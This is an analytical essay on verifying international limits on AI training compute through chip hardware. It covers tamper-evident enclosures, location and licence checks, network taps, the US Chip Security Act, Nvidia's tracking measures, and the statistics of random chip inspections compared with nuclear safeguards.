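Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of FlexHEG to rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, also starts from existing hardware. It requires guards, access controls and inspections, and doesn't rely on seals or PUFs alone to defend against tampering. This is a sensible response to the seal tests, but the owner has to accept guards and inspectors that the other side trusts.

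A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted computer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from that computer. The owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The check therefore gives good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the answer comes from that chip. If the owner has extracted the chip's key, a different computer can answer in its place.

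A chip with an on-chip licence runs until the licence expires and then needs a new one, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie and Aarne think firmware could add this to some existing accelerators with the manufacturer's help. Chips can refuse firmware without the right signature, but someone with physical access can sometimes defeat that check. A longer licence is more convenient for the owner, but it also lets him ignore a new rule for longer, up to three months with a three-month licence.

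Ansari compares two designs for licensing or metering that don't need a FlexHEG enclosure. One spreads up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to block essential functions. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they have no common protective boundary. The other design reuses the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and because firmware can access them.

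Network taps avoid the need to trust any chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would give inspectors short fingerprints of all the traffic, but not the traffic itself. The inspectors could then pick fingerprints at random and require the owner to reproduce the matching work in a secure facility. After enough successful checks, they could conclude that the data centre had little time left for undeclared work.

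Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach partly because research into detecting flaws planted in a chip during design or manufacture concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They calculate that the owner of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators might have to store 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre, and they consider this a pessimistic estimate.

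The taps make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out over the monitored links, but they can't prevent the computation itself. Someone also has to make sure that no other links exist. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring is in place rather than designing it, and they don't cover undeclared data centres.

Power meters are already common, but their readings for AI training can look much like those for climate modelling or other heavy computing. Ansari reports that software combining power readings with other signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

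### US law and Nvidia's own measures in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The requirement would apply only as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

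Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip, since periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. This is a fair point, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason. The quoted provisions don't require tamper-evident enclosures, and they cover where the chips are, not what people compute with them.

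In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is right, tracking a chip's location is much easier than building an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state.

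Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

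Nvidia has meanwhile introduced its own tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 accelerators (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). To judge whether the accelerators are in approved places, it uses data about the servers and the time their signals take. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

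The inspectors may matter more than the software, because the software runs on machines that the customer controls. Nvidia has some leverage over a neocloud, which could presumably lose its supply of new chips if it gets caught, but less over a state that already has the chips it wants.

Nvidia's accelerators also offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip produce an attestation, a signed report about itself and its software. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers showed that people with physical access can undermine attestation on server hardware already in use. Petrie and Aarne had noted in 2025 that Nvidia didn't claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. A cloud customer may accept that limit because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers, but a treaty would have to guard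 against tampering by the servers' owner.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about protecting AI models from theft, which it considers achievable on current hardware. However, it says that full governance built into the chip isn't yet available for most hardware.

### What people have built and tested

Published tests of physical protection for AI chips are scarce. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, but this tests a way of monitoring the chip rather than an enclosure.

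The most concrete experiment concerned tamper response. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Security BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes a conference talk about physically destroying an accelerator when someone tampers with it. Licensed specialists ran eight trials with different arrangements on the P100, an old Nvidia model. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

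The trials show that a chip can be destroyed this way, but they don't support the claim in the talk's summary that the method is reliable and suitable for immediate deployment. The arrangement that finally worked inside a modified cooler appears to have been tried only once, so there is no failure rate for a finished design. Nobody connected the device to a tamper sensor, so the experiment also did not test whether it would go off in time or how often it would go off by mistake. A data centre would need permits and safe containment before installing even one. Two private funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, supported the work.

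At least one company, a start-up called TamperSec, is working on enclosures. In a job advertisement for the company, forum user jonathan h wrote that its enclosure prevents changes as small as a nanometre to AI chips, but the advertisement gives no measurements to support this. Petrie and Aarne recommended having outsiders attack any new enclosure before anyone relies on it, but nobody appears to have published such a test on an enclosure for a current AI accelerator. The 2026 working paper on near-term verification says its own design is still being critiqued on paper and has not yet been attacked in a laboratory.

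The closest published measurements still come from Staat and colleagues' tests of their radio system in a working server. Petrie and Aarne list this system as an option for an AI enclosure, but note that its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

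## Whether tamper evidence is enough to verify limits on AI computing

Nobody has published evidence that an enclosure on an AI chip could withstand attack by a state, but a treaty may not need one that can. To check whether a state has kept to a limit on AI training, inspectors need tampering to leave marks that they can find on at least one chip. Ansari therefore prefers tamper-evident assurance, on the model of the IAEA, to absolute protection, so that a state may be able to attack its own chips but should leave evidence if it does. Petrie and Aarne also consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have already done, as long as nobody could tamper with many of them undetected.

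### The argument for imperfect seals

The argument has four premises:

1. A violator has to alter many chips.
2. Each alteration leaves marks that an inspector has some chance of noticing.
3. Inspectors can pick chips at random, and the host has to produce them.
4. One confirmed case is enough to expose the violation.

The first premise follows from the size of modern training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculated that a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for a year, even at full speed. A violator with a fleet of 100,000 would therefore need about 4 per cent of it to finish in a year, or about 16 per cent to finish in three months.

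Ansari adds that physical attacks on so many chips would be very hard, and sorts attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Changing firmware, disguising one kind of computing as another | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips, such as working out a key from the chip's power use | Make cheating cost more than complying |
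| State | Rewiring or probing a chip's circuits, or planting a flaw before delivery | Leave evidence that inspectors can find later |

A state laboratory can rewire a chip with a focused beam of ions, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. That is convincing for rewiring, but less so for an attack that opens an enclosure and changes something on the circuit board. If such an attack took an hour per chip, 100 technicians could alter 4,000 chips in a 40-hour week.

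Shavit was optimistic about the second premise. He wrote that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be "nearly-impossible to hide" from a later inspection, especially if the chip also had tamper-evident packaging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this check as easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". The Los Alamos results are a reason to doubt that good tamper evidence is easy to get. However, the argument can work even if inspectors overlook most of the marks left by tampering.

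For the third premise, Shavit proposes that inspectors either visit the data centre or have the selected servers taken to a neutral site, with the storage removed to protect the owner's secrets. They would check each chip's serial number, read its logs and look for tampering. A host might claim that an altered chip was lost or broken. If it had altered 10 per cent of its chips and inspectors asked for 300, it would have to explain about 30 missing chips, which would look almost as bad as a confirmed case of tampering. If it had altered 1 per cent, it would have to explain only about three, which is much easier. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests making owners keep each chip for a minimum period, so that they can't always say they have just shipped it elsewhere.

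The fourth premise is too strong, because a state could blame a single altered chip on a disloyal technician. But finding that chip would justify inspecting many more, and a state that had altered 10,000 would struggle to explain a second and third altered chip. If the state refused further inspections, Shavit would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

### How many chips to inspect

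Suppose a host has altered a share *f* of a large fleet, and an inspector who examines an altered chip has a chance *p* of noticing. Each random inspection then has a chance *f* × *p* of exposing the host. If inspectors examine *m* chips, the chance that they notice at least one altered chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f* × *p*)ᵐ

If the host has altered 10 per cent of the fleet and inspectors notice 5 per cent of the altered chips they examine, each inspection has a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting tampering. The chance that 300 inspections all fail is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one detects tampering is 78 per cent.

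| Share of fleet altered | Chance of noticing an altered chip | Detection with 300 chips | Chips needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 78% | 460 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 460 |
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 230 |

The first row shows the proponents' strongest point. These inspectors miss 19 of every 20 altered chips they examine, yet they still probably catch the host. A seal that reveals tampering this rarely might be good enough for a fleet of chips, though it would be useless for protecting a single drum of plutonium.

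The second row shows how much depends on the violator needing a large share of the fleet, and that share falls if the treaty sets a lower limit on training. In Shavit's estimates for a fleet of 100,000 H100s, inspectors need to check 60 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, but 771 for a run of about 10²⁵. Ansari points out that developers need less computing each year to build a system with a given level of ability, so a treaty that restricts what AI systems can do would have to keep lowering its limit.

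Shavit's figures also assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they noticed only 5 per cent of altered chips, they would need to examine about 1,200 chips instead of 60. Baker made the same assumption in estimating that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year worldwide, but he also assumed that there were 2.5 billion chips, a figure he described as very conservative. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If a violator had altered 10,000 of those, inspectors would need to examine about 4,700 chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching the violator if they never missed an altered chip, and about 93,000 if they noticed 5 per cent. The larger number is between three and four times the 26,000 seals that the IAEA verified in 2023, so inspections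 on that scale would be expensive but not unrealistic.

### When one attack works on every chip

The weakest part of the argument is the formula's assumption that each inspection is an independent chance to detect tampering. Once the Los Alamos team had devised an attack, repeating it on another seal of the same design cost an average of 62 cents. If every chip has the same enclosure and the host uses the same attack on each, inspectors who can't see the marks on the first chip probably won't see them on the 300th.

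Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the host has found an attack that the inspection cannot reveal at all. If it hasn't, inspectors notice 10 per cent of the altered chips they examine. On average they still notice 5 per cent, as before, and the host has again altered 10 per cent of the fleet:

| Chips inspected | Detection if every chip is an independent chance | Detection if the attack may be invisible |
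|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 300 | 78% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Examining more chips cannot raise the second figure above 50 per cent. After examining 1,000 chips, an inspectorate that assumed independence would believe it had almost certainly caught any cheating, when its real chance of having done so was at most half.

The 50 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this chance for an AI chip. Johnston and Garcia knew of no way to detect about 15 per cent of the attacks their team had demonstrated, but those were mostly attacks on cheap seals. A host can also practise on its own chips, discard the attacks that leave visible marks and use the best one on the whole fleet. Tamper evidence therefore has to reveal the best attack available to a state rather than a randomly chosen one, and the sceptics have good reason to think it often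 won't. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the part they want and for inspectors to find what attackers have hidden.

In 2026, United States prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who only read serial numbers would pass every replica, however many they checked. The paper recommends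 checking that the equipment works and examining the stickers for tampering. Turning on a server would have exposed these replicas, but it might not expose a working server that someone had altered.

### Attacks that don't require altering many chips

Some attacks would leave little or no physical damage for inspectors to find. A state that finds a flaw in the software that enforces the rules may be able to exploit it on every chip without opening any of them. If the state extracts the right signing key from a few chips, it may also be able to forge their reports.

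Ansari thinks the more serious threat from a state is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that helps to design an enclosure and makes it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. They consider such flaws very hard to rule out.

Sampling is a poor defence against a planted flaw because every chip has it. An inspector who compares a suspicious chip with a supposedly genuine one will find that they match. The inspector would have to compare the chip with its original plans, which is hard because an H100 has 80 billion transistors. A state could also plant a flaw that does nothing until someone opens the enclosure in a certain way, so the chips would pass every inspection until the state decided to cheat.

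### False alarms

Inspectors will also suspect chips that nobody has tampered with, because technicians handle servers during repairs and leave scratches and fingerprints. If an inspector wrongly suspects 1 per cent of intact chips, a sample of 300 from a fleet with no tampering will produce three false alarms on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, so a single alarm is very weak evidence of cheating.

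The number of alarms isn't much more informative. In the earlier example of a host that has altered 10 per cent of its fleet, the 30 or so altered chips in the sample produce 1.5 alarms on average and the 270 intact ones produce 2.7, for a total of 4.2. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish a cheat with about four alarms from an honest host with about three. If they accused every host with five or more, they would accuse roughly 18 per cent of honest hosts and 41 per cent of cheats.

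Inspectors need a second, more reliable test for the chips they suspect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends examining critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These are much slower than looking at a seal, but inspectors would need them for only a few chips in each sample.

Suppose a laboratory recognises 90 per cent of the altered chips that inspectors send it and wrongly condemns one intact chip in 1,000:

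| | First inspection alone | With the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging at least one altered chip, if the host has altered 10% | 78% | 74% |
| Chance of wrongly accusing an honest host | 95% | 0.3% |

The laboratory test reduces detection only slightly and removes almost all the false accusations. With monthly inspections, an honest host would face a false accusation about once every 28 years.

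A laboratory that receives only suspicious chips can't detect an attack that the first inspection always misses, so inspectors should also send it some chips that look normal. Inspectors would need an image or measurement of each chip from before delivery, or the laboratory might mistake a manufacturing variation for an alteration. Both sides also have to trust the laboratory. If the host disputes the result, inspectors will have to show their evidence, which could reveal to the host how to avoid leaving the same marks next time.

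### How AI chips differ from nuclear material

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for this kind of treaty, but chips differ from plutonium in ways that both help and hurt inspectors:

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed to cheat | Possibly one container | Thousands of chips | Helps |
| Useful life | Plutonium stays usable for decades | A few years for leading work | Helps |
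| Sending an item away for testing | Hazardous | Fairly easy, since servers are removable | Helps |
| Checking when a seal is in doubt | Inspectors can measure the material again | Inspectors can't measure past computing | Hurts |
| Time needed to cheat | Depends on the route to a weapon | Sometimes under two months | Hurts |
| Finding hidden stocks | Material emits radiation | Chips emit no such signal | Hurts |
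| Access for repairs | Stored containers can stay closed | Technicians often open servers | Hurts |
| Secrecy | Inspectors supply their own seals | Chip designs are usually trade secrets | Hurts |

The hardest difference to overcome is that inspectors can't measure what a chip did last month. Once someone has altered its records, a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that hasn't. Inspectors can rerun some of the work the host declared, but this doesn't show what else the chip did. Inspection therefore depends more on the seal on an AI chip than on the seal on a drum, whose contents inspectors can measure, so the chip's seal needs to be better.

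A host could also finish training a model between two half-yearly visits. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days. Inspectors might still find marks of tampering at the second visit, but the model would already exist, and Ansari notes that people can copy a model without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. To stop a run in progress, inspectors would have to visit every few weeks. Taking three samples of 300 chips each during the run would raise the chance of detection from 78 to 99 per cent if the samples were independent, but the chance would still be only about 50 per cent if the attack might be invisible.

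Inspectors could get better access to data centres than to nuclear sites if the parties agreed to it. Baker reports that states with an Additional Protocol, a stronger type of safeguards agreement, must admit IAEA inspectors to declared facilities at two hours' notice instead of 24. A host could hardly restore thousands of opened enclosures in two hours, but states may resist giving foreign inspectors such access.

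The value of cheating matters because inspections work mainly by deterring it. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. The state can expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of detection is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the gain and loss are equal, and 75 per cent if the gain is three times the loss. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes that protection against tampering may have to be unusually reliable, because secretly evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages. A state that thinks advanced AI will decide a war may accept a risk of exposure that would deter a company.

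Petrie and Aarne reply that protection only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most potential violators. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations less attractive through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it set up no regular inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member.

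The nuclear record is a better precedent. Baker found that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, and that no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never did. This suggests that inspections can deter states even if their seals are imperfect. It is also possible that these states simply preferred to build secret facilities. The IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear sites in four states, and in Syria, North Korea and Iran it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. (In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.)

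A state might hide unsealed chips instead of altering sealed ones. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to particular companies. A violator that had hidden 1 per cent of the other 4.5 million would have 45,000 chips, about 11 times as many as Shavit's example requires.

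Once altering a sealed chip is harder than hiding an unsealed one, a better seal adds little until inspectors get better at finding hidden chips. Imperfect seals are therefore easier to justify, but the treaty is still vulnerable to cheating with hidden chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known chips because inspectors who can't resolve their doubts could have the whole data centre switched off, which would stop a forbidden run. But their assessment covers only technical feasibility, and a major power is unlikely to let foreigners shut down its data centres over inconclusive signs of tampering, such as scratches.

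### Other layers of evidence

The usual answer to a weak seal is to add other sources of evidence. Baker describes three layers against tampering: inspections, video surveillance and human sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers for checking AI development more broadly. Three are technical, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

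Extra layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an invisible attack limits seal inspections to a 50 per cent chance of detection, and there is a separate 30 per cent chance that an employee will report the cheating. Together they give a 65 per cent chance of detection. A camera may add less, because the host may be able to tamper with it too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects states to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Monitoring chips has another advantage over monitoring plutonium here, because altering thousands of chips takes more people than opening one drum. But Petrie and Aarne think a state could use hundreds of specialists in a secret operation.

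### Mixing seal designs

Using different kinds of seal would make it harder for one attack to work everywhere, but only if the inspectors combine them in the right way. Suppose there are two unrelated designs, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a weakness that lets the host open it invisibly. The host knows which designs are weak and wants to alter 10 per cent of its chips:

| Arrangement | Chance that the host can cheat invisibly |
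|---|---|
| One design on every chip | 50% |
| Each design on half of the chips | 75% |
| Both designs on every chip | 25% |

Dividing the fleet between two seal designs makes things worse, because the host needs to defeat only one of them and can leave the other chips alone. If every chip has both designs, the host must defeat both. The designs would have to work in different ways, such as a random pattern on the lid and an electrical mesh inside it, because two brands of adhesive tape might both fail to the same solvent.

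Johnston's objection to the many seals on New Jersey's voting machines also applies here, because two seals that inspectors know well are probably better than six they barely look at.

### Open designs

Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG system to be open source so that every party can check it. A host could use the published plans to practise its attack, but a state that owns thousands of the devices can take some apart anyway. Secrecy would therefore do little to stop a state, and publication would let outsiders find weaknesses before the treaty depended on the design.

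Inspectors could publish how the enclosure works and still keep secret which chips they will choose, which laboratory tests they will use and the reference images of individual chips. A host would then have to prepare for every test they might use. Publishing the plans can't show that a factory followed them, so inspectors would also need to take some finished chips apart.

### Taking chips apart

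Destructive examination lets inspectors look for damage inside the enclosure and the chip, where a host would find it much harder to hide. If a laboratory could recognise 90 per cent of altered chips, it would need to destroy 25 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a host that had altered 10 per cent of its fleet. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would cost $750,000, not counting the laboratory work. If the host had altered only 1 per cent, the laboratory would need to destroy about 255 chips for the same chance of detection, costing about $7.7 million. Both sums are small compared with the cost of a large data centre.

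Avellar and Grunewald propose collecting chips through random return requests, which require the owner to send back particular chips at short notice. They rate this as highly effective for checking that exported chips are still where they should be, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. A treaty could use the same method to choose chips for laboratory examination, which would then take place outside the host's building.

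The main problem is whether anyone can examine the hardware well enough. Ansari cites an assessment that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes destroying hardware samples, is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a research target. Even a good laboratory would not solve the problem of a flaw present in every chip unless it could compare the chips with trustworthy plans.

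### Paying people to defeat the enclosure

The argument for imperfect seals depends on how often inspectors notice an altered chip and how likely an attack is to escape them completely. Nobody knows either number, but adversarial testing before deployment could provide at least rough estimates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such testing as work still to be done, and suggests that companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest could do it.

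The test would have to include the inspectors as well as the enclosure, with altered chips hidden among many intact ones. If the inspectors examined 60 altered chips and caught none, that would be good evidence that they catch fewer than 5 per cent, because inspectors who caught 5 per cent would miss all 60 less than one time in 20. If they caught 30, the sampling argument would look much stronger, at least for that attack.

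A state may think of an attack that the testers didn't, so several teams should try to defeat the enclosure. They should earn a large reward for any method that inspectors consistently miss, since a company that hopes to sell 100,000 enclosures has little reason to pay for a test it might fail.
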